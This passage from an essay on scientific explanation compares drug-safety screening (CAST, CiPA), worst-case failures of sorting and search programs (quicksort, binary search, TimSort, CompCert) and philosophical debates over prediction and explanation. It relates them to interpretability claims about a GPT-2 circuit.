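Doctors applying the trial's result also had to judge which patients it covered. The 1989 report recommended against the two drugs for patients like those in the trial, and stated that nobody knew whether the result applied to others. Treatment guidelines later extended the warning to many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that this went beyond the evidence, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that only 19% of the trial's patients had had a blocked artery reopened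 by catheter, a treatment that is now routine. Applying a warning too widely is usually safer than doing the same with a claim of benefit, but it can still deprive patients of a useful drug.

### Predicting which drugs cause a rarer rhythm

Counting deaths was enough to reveal the harm in CAST because deaths were fairly common. Some drugs cause a lethal rhythm so rarely that even a trial of several thousand people would probably include no cases. Drug developers therefore try to predict this danger from how a drug acts on heart cells.

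The rhythm is torsades de pointes, a fast, twisting pattern that can turn into fibrillation. Much of the potassium current that brings a heart cell back to rest passes through the hERG channel. If a drug blocks hERG, the cell's voltage stays high for longer, which gives calcium channels time to reopen. Calcium then flows in and can raise the voltage again before the cell has recovered. This may start an extra beat, which can circle because some regions of the heart recover later than others.

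In a simple model of binding, a drug at concentration $c$ blocks a fraction

$$\frac{c}{c+\mathrm{IC}_{50}}$$

of the channels, where $\mathrm{IC}_{50}$ is the concentration that blocks half of them. A traditional rule of thumb is to keep a drug's highest concentration in patients at least 30 times below its $\mathrm{IC}_{50}$, which limits the block to 1/31, or about 3%. The rule catches many dangerous drugs but also rejects safe ones. Verapamil, for example, blocks hERG strongly but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks the calcium current that would set off the extra beat.

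The Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), which regulators, companies and academic researchers launched in 2013, tries to account for such combinations. Laboratories measure how strongly a drug blocks hERG and several other channels. Researchers then enter the results into a computer model of a human heart cell, a much larger relative of the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and calculate the net charge that six currents carry across the membrane during one beat:

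$$q_{\text{net}} = \int_{\text{one beat}} \big(I_{\mathrm{CaL}} + I_{\mathrm{NaL}} + I_{\mathrm{Kr}} + I_{\mathrm{Ks}} + I_{\mathrm{K1}} + I_{\mathrm{to}}\big)\,dt.$$

The first two currents carry calcium and sodium into the cell and count as negative. The other four carry potassium out, including $I_{\mathrm{Kr}}$, which flows through hERG. The lower the total, the closer the cell is to firing again too early. Blocking hERG lowers the total, and blocking the calcium current or the late sodium current raises it. The researchers average the total over concentrations from one to four times the drug's usual peak in patients, and use this average to classify the drug as low, intermediate or high risk.

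An expert panel had sorted 28 well-known drugs into these categories. The researchers developed the method on 12 of them, then tested it unchanged on the other 16. In 2019, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that it had met every performance target set in advance, on two separate sets of laboratory measurements. This is a real prediction from a mechanism, though 16 drugs is a small sample, and the method was judged against the panel's categories instead of a measured rate of torsades.

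Regulators have been cautious about relying on CiPA's model. In 2022 they added advice on judging models of this kind to the international guidelines, and as of 2025 developers could submit results from such models as supporting evidence. The guidelines did not require developers to use CiPA's model, and the older hERG and animal tests remained standard.

CiPA would probably not have prevented the deaths in CAST, because it screens for torsades. Tamargo and colleagues describe torsades as a rare effect of flecainide and say the drug's main danger comes from blocking sodium channels in damaged tissue. CiPA models a single healthy cell, so it cannot simulate an electrical wave circling damaged tissue. Developers can screen for torsades because they already know its mechanism.

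Even if the model ranks drugs correctly, it does not identify which patients will have an attack, and most people who take a high-risk drug never have one. Low blood potassium, a slow heartbeat and some inherited conditions delay a cell's recovery, and some of these can change from one week to the next. A doctor can use these factors to avoid prescribing the drug to people at obvious risk, but cannot tell which of the remaining patients will have an attack, or when.

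## Sorting and searching programs

Doctors had to learn by experiment what encainide and flecainide would do, because nobody has a complete description of a human heart, but programmers can read every instruction in a program. Quicksort and TimSort sort lists, and binary search finds an item in a sorted list. All three work very well on typical lists, but each has rare inputs that make it crash or run thousands of times more slowly. This makes them a good test of the claim that software engineers are content with explanations that fall short of the adversarial standard.

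### Quicksort on average and at worst

Quicksort picks one item from the list, called the pivot, and compares every other item with it. It moves smaller items to the pivot's left and larger ones to its right. The pivot is then in its final place, and the program sorts each side the same way.

The speed depends on how evenly the pivots divide the list. If every pivot lands near the middle, a list of a million items needs only about 20 rounds of splitting. If every pivot is the smallest item left, each round removes just one item, and the number of comparisons is

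$$(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n-1)}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{2}.$$

Random pivots come much closer to the good case. Take two items that will end up $k$ places apart in the sorted list. Quicksort compares them only if one of the two becomes a pivot before any item that belongs between them, which has a probability of $2/(k+1)$. There are $n-k$ such pairs, so the average number of comparisons is

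$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{2(n-k)}{k+1} \approx 2n \ln n \approx 1.39\, n \log_2 n.$$

For a million items, the formula gives roughly 28 million comparisons on average, while the worst case takes 500 billion. At the speed Sedgewick and Wayne assume for a home computer in *Algorithms*, the average case takes a third of a second and the worst case takes 83 minutes. The standard deviation is about $0.65n$, or 650,000 comparisons for this list, so nearly every run is close to the average. Sedgewick and Wayne consider a lightning strike on the computer more likely than the worst case.

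This claim is stated for lists without repeated items, and it assumes that the list is in random order or that the program picks its pivots at random. Sedgewick and Wayne's version shuffles every list first to make sure the order is random. But *Killing Quicksort* (research!rsc, 2008) points out that most versions make no random choices and are fast only if the data are random enough, although most people treat quicksort as a fast algorithm.

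Real data can fall outside the scope without anyone intending harm. Sedgewick and Wayne describe a standard sorting function that took minutes to sort a random list of zeros and ones, when it should have taken seconds. Some versions of quicksort are slow when many items are equal, as they are in such a list. The formula for distinct items was still correct, but it did not predict this delay.

### A program that builds bad lists

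McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, presented a short program that constructs a bad list for almost any version of quicksort, without access to its code. The main target was qsort, the standard sorting function in C. It does not inspect the items itself but calls a comparison function, provided by the user, that reports which of two items is smaller. McIlroy wrote a comparison function that makes up its answers during the sort.

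At the start, no item has a value. When qsort compares two items without values, McIlroy's function gives one of them a value higher than any it has given so far. Items without values count as larger than all items with values. The function treats the item that keeps turning up in comparisons as the probable pivot and gives it a value first. Nearly everything else then counts as larger than the pivot, so the split is extremely uneven. The answers never contradict one another, and by the end they define a list that would have produced all of them.

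In the Digital Unix version of qsort, each round removed only two items, and the total came to

$$(n-1) + (n-3) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n^2}{4},$$

or 250 billion comparisons for a million items. A common precaution is to look at three items and use the middle one as the pivot. It made no difference, because finding the middle one also causes two items to receive values, so the list still shrinks by two per round. One version examined more items before choosing. McIlroy reasoned that its list should shrink by six per round, which would make the attack nearly three times weaker. The measured count was $0.088n^2$, compared with $0.25n^2$ for the others.

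McIlroy could therefore both produce the bad list and calculate how much damage the attack would do. The attack also depends on knowing how quicksort works. When McIlroy tried it on insertion sort, it forced only $n-1$ comparisons, the fewest possible.

The claim about quicksort's average speed is still true, because a million items can be ordered in so many ways that a few very slow orders barely affect the average. Textbooks give the worst case alongside the average, so McIlroy showed how to trigger a slowdown that people already knew was possible. His result would have refuted a claim that quicksort is always fast.

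Random pivots don't stop McIlroy's function, because it determines the comparison results after the program has chosen the pivot. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, which routinely tests the operating system's sorting function with this attack, lists 8,388,649 comparisons for 4,096 items with random pivots, almost exactly $n^2/2$. Introsort, which starts as quicksort and switches to a steadier algorithm when the splits are too uneven, needed 151,580.

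The finished list is much less dangerous, because a program that sorts it again with new random pivots will almost certainly be fast. Lecture notes from Stanford therefore present random pivots as a defence against adversarial input. A version with fixed pivots has no such protection. Alexandrescu (2013), in *Worst-case performance of quickSort / getPivot*, objected that an attacker who controls the comparison function could do far worse than slow down a sort. Another programmer replied that a two-phase attack was quite likely, in which the attacker builds the list on their own copy of the program and then sends it to somebody who uses the same version.

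### The sum that overflows

Binary search looks at the middle item of a sorted list, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats this with what remains. A list of a billion items takes about 30 steps. The program keeps track of the two ends of the remaining stretch and computes its middle as

$$\text{mid} = \frac{\text{low} + \text{high}}{2},$$

rounded down.

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, explained why this line is wrong. Java stores these positions in 32 binary digits, and the largest number that fits is $2^{31}-1 = 2{,}147{,}483{,}647$. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Consider a list of 1.5 billion items, numbered from 0 to 1,499,999,999. The first middle position is 749,999,999. If the target comes later in the list, low becomes 750,000,000, and the sum is 2,249,999,999. The computer stores it as

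$$2{,}249{,}999{,}999 - 2^{32} = -2{,}044{,}967{,}297.$$

Half of that is not a position in any list. Java stops with an error, and a C program may do anything.

On this list, every search for an item beyond the middle fails at the second step. The failure looked rare only because lists of more than about a billion items were rare. Bloch writes that such lists were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

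In *Programming Pearls*, a well-known book from 1986, Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and then tested it, but nobody noticed its error for two decades. Bloch's version in Java's standard library contained the same error for about nine years, until the error broke somebody's program.

Bentley had written that the line sets the middle to the average of the two ends, rounded down. This is true of whole numbers in mathematics, but not always of 32-bit integers in a program. *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (Factor Language Blog, 2006) blames languages that use this kind of arithmetic. That is a fair defence of binary search as a mathematical procedure, but not of the claim that the program was correct. Bentley had set a demanding standard for such claims. His book notes that binary searches were published from 1946 onwards, but none worked for lists of every size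 until 1962.

One repair is to compute $\text{low} + (\text{high}-\text{low})/2$, which never produces a number larger than high. Bloch also suggested a repair for C, but it relied on an addition whose result the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

Bloch concluded that programmers must test a program as well as prove it correct. But Bentley had also tested the program, and no test on a list of ordinary size could have revealed the error. A proof that accounted for the limit on integer size would have revealed it, because its author would have had to show that the sum never exceeds that limit.

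### TimSort's rule on run lengths

Tim Peters designed TimSort for Python in 2002, and Bloch later adapted it for Java. De Gouw, in *Colloquium Computer Science*, estimates that billions of computers and phones use it. TimSort takes advantage of the already ordered stretches, called runs, that real lists often contain. It finds the runs one after another, lengthens any that are too short, and merges neighbouring runs until only one remains.

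It doesn't merge every run at once, so it has to store the lengths of the runs that are waiting. A rule is supposed to keep the number of waiting runs small. If $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ are their lengths, from the oldest to the newest, then for every $i$

$$r_i > r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} \quad\text{and}\quad r_i > r_{i+1}.$$

Apart from the newest run, which can be shorter, the smallest lengths that obey the rule are 16, 17, 34, 52, 87 and so on, counting back from the newest. They grow so fast that even the longest list Java allows can hold at most 39 waiting runs. Java therefore reserved 40 places for long lists.

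Whenever a new run arrives, TimSort checks the rule for the newest three runs and merges some if the rule fails. A comment in the Java code stated that this restores the rule for all the waiting runs. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give a counterexample. Suppose the waiting lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, which obey the rule, and a run of 30 arrives:

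$$120,\; 80,\; 25,\; 20,\; 30.$$

Since 25 is less than $20+30$, the rule fails. TimSort merges 20 with the shorter of its two neighbours, which is 25, and gets

$$120,\; 80,\; 45,\; 30.$$

TimSort checks the newest three runs again. They pass, because 80 is greater than $45+30$ and 45 is greater than 30, so it stops merging. But 120 is less than $80+45$, so the rule now fails for the oldest run, which TimSort didn't check.

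TimSort will still sort this list correctly, but runs can now be shorter than the rule allows, so more of them can be waiting to be merged at once. If enough violations build up, TimSort has no places left to store the waiting runs and crashes.

De Gouw and four colleagues discovered this in 2015 while trying to prove Java's version correct. They used KeY, a program that checks proofs about Java code and finds most of the steps itself. De Gouw and de Boer say they had already verified two simpler sorting programs and wanted a harder challenge. The proof failed because TimSort had a bug, and the step where it failed showed where the rule breaks.

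They then worked backwards from the flaw to an input. They calculated run lengths that would make every second waiting run break the rule, and turned these lengths into a list of zeros and ones. Lengths of 2, 3 and 4, for example, become 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, because each 1 ends a rising run. The program that does this is in *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, a bug report they sent to OpenJDK, the project that maintains Java. With 67,108,864 items, the list needed 41 places, and Java crashed.

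Testing had missed this flaw for years, and random lists would almost certainly never have revealed it. The researchers could calculate the input from the rule and the code, whereas people had to search for the strings memorised by small networks. The smallest list known to crash Java had 67 million items, but a list of 275 can contain the five runs in the example. A programmer might have found the flaw much earlier by checking the rule itself during ordinary tests, as well as the final order.

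The comment in the code was wrong, not just limited, because it claimed that the rule held for every waiting run on every list. Even one rare exception refutes a claim like that. The three-step rule for GPT-2's name circuit has a similar weakness, because people can easily read it as having no exceptions when the main evidence for it was an average.

### Repairing a program without understanding it

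De Gouw's team proposed two repairs. Java could reserve 49 places instead of 40, or TimSort could check the newest four runs instead of three. In the example above, the stricter check would detect the problem with 120, and TimSort would continue merging. Python adopted the stricter check, and Android adopted a variation on it. Java's maintainers chose to reserve 49 places.

They had already raised the limit for medium-sized lists from 19 to 24 after an earlier crash. During the review of the new change, in OpenJDK's *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on arrays longer than 1073741824*, one developer asked where the "magic number 49" had come from and how anyone knew it was big enough.

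It was not big enough. The number came from a calculation by hand, which relied on a proof that two neighbouring runs can never both violate the rule. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, found an error in that proof. Lengths of 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27, for example, end up as

$$109,\; 83,\; 56,\; 28,\; 27,$$

in which both 109 and 83 violate the rule. Auger and colleagues built a list that needed 50 places, and Java crashed again. According to OpenJDK's *Execution error in Java's Timsort*, the maintainers fixed the problem in versions 11.0.1 and 12.

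De Gouw and colleagues had objected that the larger number treated the symptom and left Java with an algorithm that nobody fully understood. They did not know how to state a correct rule for it. For the version with the stricter check, however, they used KeY to prove that the program never runs out of places. The proof showed that this version always finishes without an error, but not that the resulting list is in order.

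The rest of the explanation was mostly correct despite the false rule. Auger and colleagues proved that the flawed version is as fast as people had assumed, though the proof is much more complicated without the rule.

An explanation of a program can also be false when the program has no failures to find. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017) proved the correctness of the other sorting program in Java's standard library, a variant of quicksort. However, a statement in the source code about what stays true during one of its loops was false. Looking only for lists that the program sorts wrongly would never have revealed this error.

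### Do software engineers accept less?

In everyday work, programmers can clearly explain what a program normally does without predicting its rare failures. Documentation describes what a function does in normal use, and debugging usually starts after something has gone wrong. Auger and colleagues note that several major languages had used TimSort for more than ten years before anyone proved that it is always fast. Java's maintainers were willing to fix a TimSort crash by raising a number, although one of them had asked how anyone knew the number was large enough. This was defensible, because a list that triggers the crash is very unlikely to occur by chance.

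Programmers set a higher standard when an attacker may choose the input. Someone could use TimSort's flaw to crash a service that sorts other people's data, and it would hardly matter that the crash almost never happens by accident. One small example of this standard is OpenBSD's routine use of McIlroy's attack.

Formal verification is stricter still, because an engineer must prove that no input within the stated assumptions makes the program fail. This is more than finding some of the failures, but the two aims can support each other, as when an attempt to prove TimSort correct uncovered a failure.

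The best evidence that the extra strictness is worthwhile comes from compilers, which translate programs into instructions a processor can carry out. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the translated versions. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 errors. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

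One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved with a computer's help that its translations behave as the original program specifies. Yang and colleagues found mistranslations in it only outside the part that the proof covered. In one case, a comparison that should have given 1 gave 0. This error and five like it were in an early, unverified stage of translation, and CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of that stage.

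CompCert also produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 binary digits available, much like the sum in binary search. Its mathematical description of the processor left out this limit because the developers assumed the next program in the chain would reject such numbers. That program did reject them, so no wrong code resulted.

CompCert was the only compiler in which the tool found no errors in the middle stages, where compilers rearrange a program to make it faster. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the tool could find no mistranslations at all in the version of CompCert under development. This is strong evidence for the proof, because the tool had found mistranslations in every other compiler.

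Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list places outside the proof where an error could still lead to wrong code, including the descriptions of C and of the processors, and the way CompCert calls external algorithms. CompCert's *Context and motivations* also defines correct behaviour more narrowly than a user might expect, as the program's inputs and outputs, its accesses to certain specially marked data, and whether and how it ends. This leaves out running time, so CompCert's guarantee would still hold if quicksort took 83 minutes over a bad list.

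Software engineering therefore only partly supports the view that the adversarial standard is too strict. It shows that a modest explanation is enough for many purposes, and that an average-case claim can be exactly right while leaving out the worst case. But engineers also have stricter methods, which they use when the stakes justify the extra effort.

These methods would be hard to apply to a language model, because a proof needs a precise statement of what the program should do. Yang and colleagues observe that verification cannot catch many compiler errors because nobody wrote down the conditions that the compiler should have checked. One line is enough to specify a sorting program, since the output must contain the same items as the input in sorted order. Nobody has written a comparable statement of how a language model should continue an arbitrary text.

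## Syphilis and paresis: whether explanation must predict at all

Some philosophers doubt that an explanation has to predict anything, even the event it explains. Their best-known example is paresis, a late form of syphilis that damages the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, so a doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the earlier infection. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so the doctor could not have predicted it.

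### Explanation as late prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven published the example in 1959 as an objection to a theory that Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, had set out. One of their illustrations is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. When the heat reaches the mercury, it expands more than the glass did. The explanation combines general laws $L_1,\dots,L_r$, such as how much mercury expands, with particular conditions $C_1,\dots,C_k$, such as the hot water. Together they logically imply a description $E$ of what happened:

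$$C_1,\dots,C_k,\;L_1,\dots,L_r \;\vdash\; E.$$

Somebody who knew the laws and conditions beforehand could have used the same argument to predict the drop. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction. By that test, "the car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

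Hempel (1965), in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, split this idea into two claims. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could be an explanation. There are good reasons to reject the second. White spots inside the cheeks are an early sign of measles, but they don't explain the fever that follows. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, adds the example of a man who regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills. We can predict with certainty that he won't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why.

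In neural networks, too, something that predicts a failure may be only a symptom. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found an internal feature in GPT-2 that predicted errors on sentences about keys, but removing it did not correct them.

### Hempel's missing factor

According to Salmon, about 25% of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis. The best prediction for any one of them is therefore that they won't. Scriven argued that syphilis still explains paresis when it occurs.

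Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain paresis. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket doesn't explain why somebody won. He thought a full explanation would include whatever distinguishes the patients who develop paresis from those who don't. His example was skin cancer caused by ultraviolet light. Many people receive a strong dose and stay healthy. If only some people are sensitive to the light, then exposure and sensitivity together explain a patient's cancer, and a doctor who knew about both could have predicted it. The only reason the doctor couldn't is that the cancer was the first evidence that the patient was sensitive.

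Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing and denied that they are circular. A person who asks why something happened already accepts that it happened, so the explanation doesn't have to prove it. Researchers might also find a separate test for sensitivity, which doctors could use to identify patients at risk in advance.

This reply is consistent, but it considerably weakens the original thesis, which now requires only that someone with all the relevant facts could have made the prediction. Doctors may not have those facts for a long time. The reply also assumes that a further factor exists. If chance partly determines who gets paresis, there may be no further factor to find, just as most physicists believe there is none that determines when a radioactive atom decays.

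Hempel did allow explanations based on statistical laws, provided they made the outcome very likely. Salmon discusses his example of a patient who recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Suppose 950 of 1,000 treated patients recover quickly. But 40 of the 1,000 have a resistant strain, and only two of those recover quickly. Then

$$P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{penicillin}) = \frac{950}{1{,}000} = 0.95, \qquad P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{penicillin, resistant}) = \frac{2}{40} = 0.05.$$

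Both figures are correct, but they support opposite predictions about a patient with the resistant strain. Hempel therefore required people to use the probability for the narrowest relevant group they know the case belongs to. A doctor who has never heard of resistant strains may use the 95% figure. The adversarial standard would also require the doctor to look for groups like the 40.

### Evolution and the extinction of the dinosaurs

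Scriven's other main example was evolutionary biology, which he thought could explain how species arose but couldn't predict new ones. Stephen Toulmin later made a similar argument about Darwin's theory. Hempel answered that people confuse the history of life with the theory of mutation and natural selection. The history records that dinosaurs appeared and died out, but doesn't explain why. To explain the extinction, biologists would need many further facts about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors. If those facts were specific enough, they would also have made the extinction predictable, at least as a probability.

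Douglas (2009), in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, points out that evolutionary theory makes many predictions of another kind. It implies that people should find certain fossils in rocks of a given age, and that they won't find human remains alongside a *Tyrannosaurus*. These count as predictions even though the animals died long ago, because nobody yet knows what is in the rock.

Douglas thinks Hempel and Oppenheim asked for too much when they required an explanation to predict the event it explains, and that philosophers then overreacted by largely dropping prediction from their theories of explanation. Douglas instead requires a scientific explanation to help people make some new predictions that they can test. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails this requirement, because it implies nothing about other animals that anyone could successfully check.

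### When a low probability is enough

Salmon thought the paresis example was a convincing objection to Hempel's demand for a high probability. An alternative is to ask whether the infection changed the probability of paresis. Suppose 400 people in a town of 10,000 have untreated syphilis, and 100 of them develop paresis. A randomly chosen resident has a 1% chance of paresis, a resident with untreated syphilis has a 25% chance, and any other resident has no chance. If raising the probability is enough to explain an outcome, the infection explains the paresis even though 25% is well below half.

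Another approach uses the fact that only people with syphilis develop paresis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* considers a radioactive source that may or may not kill a cat. Under its rough condition, based on work by the philosopher James Woodward, the source explains the death if the source was present and the cat died, the cat would have lived without the source, and the source has some chance of killing on other occasions too. Syphilis and paresis meet the same condition.

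Unfortunately, the same is true of a lottery ticket and a win. The winner would not have won without a ticket, and other people with tickets sometimes win. We can accept this if we state the question more carefully. The ticket explains why the winner won when a neighbour without a ticket did not, but not why the winner beat the other ticket holders. Similarly, syphilis explains why this patient has paresis and an uninfected person doesn't. It cannot explain why another infected person escaped paresis, which is what Hempel wanted explained.

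Even the more limited explanation has great practical value. Doctors who treat syphilis with penicillin early enough prevent paresis without knowing which patients would have developed it. An explanation can therefore be good enough to prevent rare failures even if it can't predict them. Similarly, screening drugs for torsades can keep a dangerous drug off the market without identifying the patients it would have harmed.

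### Which arguments carry over

An argument about paresis may be irrelevant to the dispute over neural networks. Paresis is a rare outcome that people explain after it has happened, whereas critics in the neural network dispute ask whether people who explain a common outcome should also have predicted rare ones.

Scriven's conclusion is of limited help to someone who wants to reject the adversarial standard. He showed at most that people can explain an event without being able to predict that same event. Wang and colleagues' account of why GPT-2 completes a sentence with "Mary" also predicts that it will, and the events they failed to predict were different from the ones they explained.

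For the same reason, Hempel and Oppenheim's view does not support the adversarial standard. Even if they were right, an explanation of GPT-2's correct answers would have to predict only those answers. Requiring it to predict the errors too would take a further argument, such as the one about the bone, where the explanation left out information that affected answers it was supposed to cover.

Scriven's argument does apply to explanations of individual failures. When Pearce and colleagues explained why a network classified a handwritten 2 as a 7, their explanation could be correct even if the network correctly classified other 2s with the same flat top and steep diagonal. It would then be incomplete in the same way as the paresis explanation.

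Hempel's reply also applies to networks, and works better for them than for patients. GPT-2 computes the same scores every time it is given the same sentence, so chance doesn't affect which name scores highest. If it makes an error on one sentence about a bone and not on another, some difference between the sentences must be responsible. Researchers can be sure that the missing factor exists, although it may be too complicated to describe usefully.

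Douglas's requirement seems a sensible minimum for both situations. The name circuit meets this requirement because it led Wang and colleagues to the attack with a second "Mary". But the requirement is much weaker than the adversarial standard, because a person could meet it by correctly predicting behaviour on ordinary inputs alone.

### A spring and its elastic limit

Woodward's own theory of explanation, which he set out in a 2003 book, is more useful for judging scope. On his account, an explanation has to show what would have happened if something had been different. The relationship behind it must continue to hold when somebody changes one of the quantities involved, a property Woodward calls invariance. A falling barometer does not explain a storm, because pushing the needle down by hand will not cause one. But a relationship can still be explanatory if it holds under only some changes,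 and those changes are its range.

Hooke's law is a simple example. If a force $F$ stretches a spring by a distance $x$, then

$$F = kx,$$

where $k$ measures how stiff the spring is. Let $k$ be 1,000 newtons per metre. A weight of 10 newtons stretches the spring by 1 centimetre, and a weight of 20 newtons would have stretched it by 2. The law therefore explains the stretch in Woodward's sense. Past a certain load, called the elastic limit, the metal deforms permanently and the law stops working. At 200 newtons it gives a stretch of 20 centimetres, but the real spring might stretch much farther and would not return to its original length.

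An engineer can explain the stiffness too. For a coil of wire,

$$k = \frac{G d^4}{8 D^3 n},$$

where $G$ is the metal's resistance to twisting, $d$ the thickness of the wire, $D$ the width of the coil and $n$ the number of turns. Steel has a $G$ of about 80 billion newtons per square metre. With wire 2 millimetres thick, a coil 20 millimetres wide and 20 turns, the formula gives the 1,000 newtons per metre above. It also answers further questions about changes. Wire twice as thick would make the spring 16 times as stiff, for example.

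Neither formula contains the elastic limit, which depends on a separate property, the twisting stress $\tau$ that the metal can bear before it deforms permanently. The largest safe load is roughly

$$F_{\max} \approx \frac{\pi d^3 \tau}{8D}.$$

The spring can carry about 126 newtons if $\tau$ is 800 million newtons per square metre, and about 63 if $\tau$ is half that. Steels vary widely in strength but hardly at all in stiffness, so two springs can behave identically under every ordinary load but fail at very different loads. Someone who knew everything that affects ordinary stretching could still not tell which spring will fail first.

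The spring example supports the critics of the adversarial standard better than the imaginary adding program did. The program's exception was in a separate piece of code, so it was easy to say that the explanation was about something else. In the spring, the same wire produces both the ordinary stretching and the failure. Explaining the stretching still doesn't require predicting the failure, because the metal's strength makes no difference until the load gets close to the limit.

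GPT-2's natural errors are different. The object affects the model's behaviour on ordinary sentences, as if a spring's colour affected how far it stretched under 10 newtons. The circuit omits this influence, even though it matters within the circuit's own range. That is a stronger criticism than that the same components produce both right and wrong answers.

### Which details an explanation needs

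Philosophical critics of mechanistic explanation have argued that its supporters must accept an extreme view of completeness. On this view, a model of a mechanism is complete only if it describes everything about it, and any added detail improves the model. An explanation of the spring would then be better if it included the strength of the steel and even the colour of the paint.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan rejected this view in 2020. They argued that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on which contrast people want to explain. The spring's strength is irrelevant to why it stretched by 2 centimetres and not 1, but essential to why it stayed stretched when it might have sprung back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that Craver accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often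 be unwieldy, and that people have legitimate practical reasons to leave details out.

Hempel had made a related point about an example of Scriven's, in which somebody's knee hits a table and knocks a bottle of ink onto the carpet. The knock explains why the carpet is stained, but nobody would say it explains the stain's exact size and shape. An explanation can leave out such details without being defective if it was never meant to account for them.

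Leaving out a detail can make an explanation more informative. "Steel springs obey Hooke's law under light loads" covers more cases than the same claim about blue steel springs. This is one reason to prefer a circuit with 26 attention heads to a list of everything GPT-2 computes, as long as the omitted heads don't affect the behaviour being explained.

The name circuit is meant to explain why GPT-2 prefers the recipient's name to the giver's. Changing the object given can reverse that preference, so the object is a relevant detail, and the explanation is incomplete by Craver and Kaplan's standard because it omits it. One can make this criticism without requiring explanations in general to predict rare failures.

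It is hard to tell which details are relevant. Object information rarely changes GPT-2's answer, so researchers who measure average effects may see almost no effect and leave it out of their explanation. Zhang and colleagues found its influence by focusing on the errors. Failures can reveal details that also matter on ordinary inputs, so even someone who accepts the more modest standard of completeness has a reason to study them.

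### Moving the boundary after a failure

If we allow every explanation a limited range, its supporters may narrow that range after each counterexample. Hempel and Oppenheim required that an explanation be testable by experiment or observation, and narrowing the range whenever the explanation fails would violate that requirement.

But people can sometimes revise an explanation after a failure without making it untestable. Douglas mentions Uranus, which did not follow the path that Newton's laws seemed to require. Astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They could check this by looking for the planet, and they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and some astronomers proposed another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan. Nobody found it, and the laws turned out to be at fault.

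The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, whose work Salmon describes, studied laws that contain the word "unless", such as "No rubber band is brittle unless it is very old or very cold." Bromberger thought that scientists often make progress by trying a general rule and then adding exceptions. These exceptions are informative because anyone can put a new rubber band in a freezer and see whether it becomes brittle. "No rubber band is brittle unless something has made it brittle" would pass every test, but only because it doesn't rule anything out.

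Researchers should therefore define the scope of an explanation by conditions that other people can check without first seeing whether the explanation succeeds. "Hooke's law holds for this spring up to 126 newtons" meets this requirement, whereas "Hooke's law holds until the spring is overloaded" does not, if "overloaded" just means that the law has failed. Restricting the name circuit to sentences that GPT-2 completes correctly has a similar defect. Restricting it to particular templates and objects would be acceptable, though it would also make the explanation less useful. (A claim about every input, like the one in TimSort's source code, leaves no room for such a restriction.)

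Even excellent predictions depend on conditions of this kind. Hempel notes that astronomers who predict the position of Mars must assume that no unexpected comet hits it. That is a reasonable limit because people can detect a comet without checking whether Mars is where the astronomers predicted.

Researchers also have to state the scope before they test it. Douglas adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that a successful prediction is better evidence than an equally good fit to known facts, because someone who already knows the facts may have adjusted the theory to fit them. Likewise, if researchers find that a circuit fails on sentences about bones and exclude those sentences from its scope, those failures are poor evidence that they have set the scope correctly. To test the scope, they would need to check whether the circuit reproduces GPT-2's answers, right or wrong, on new sentences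 about other objects, including rare ones.
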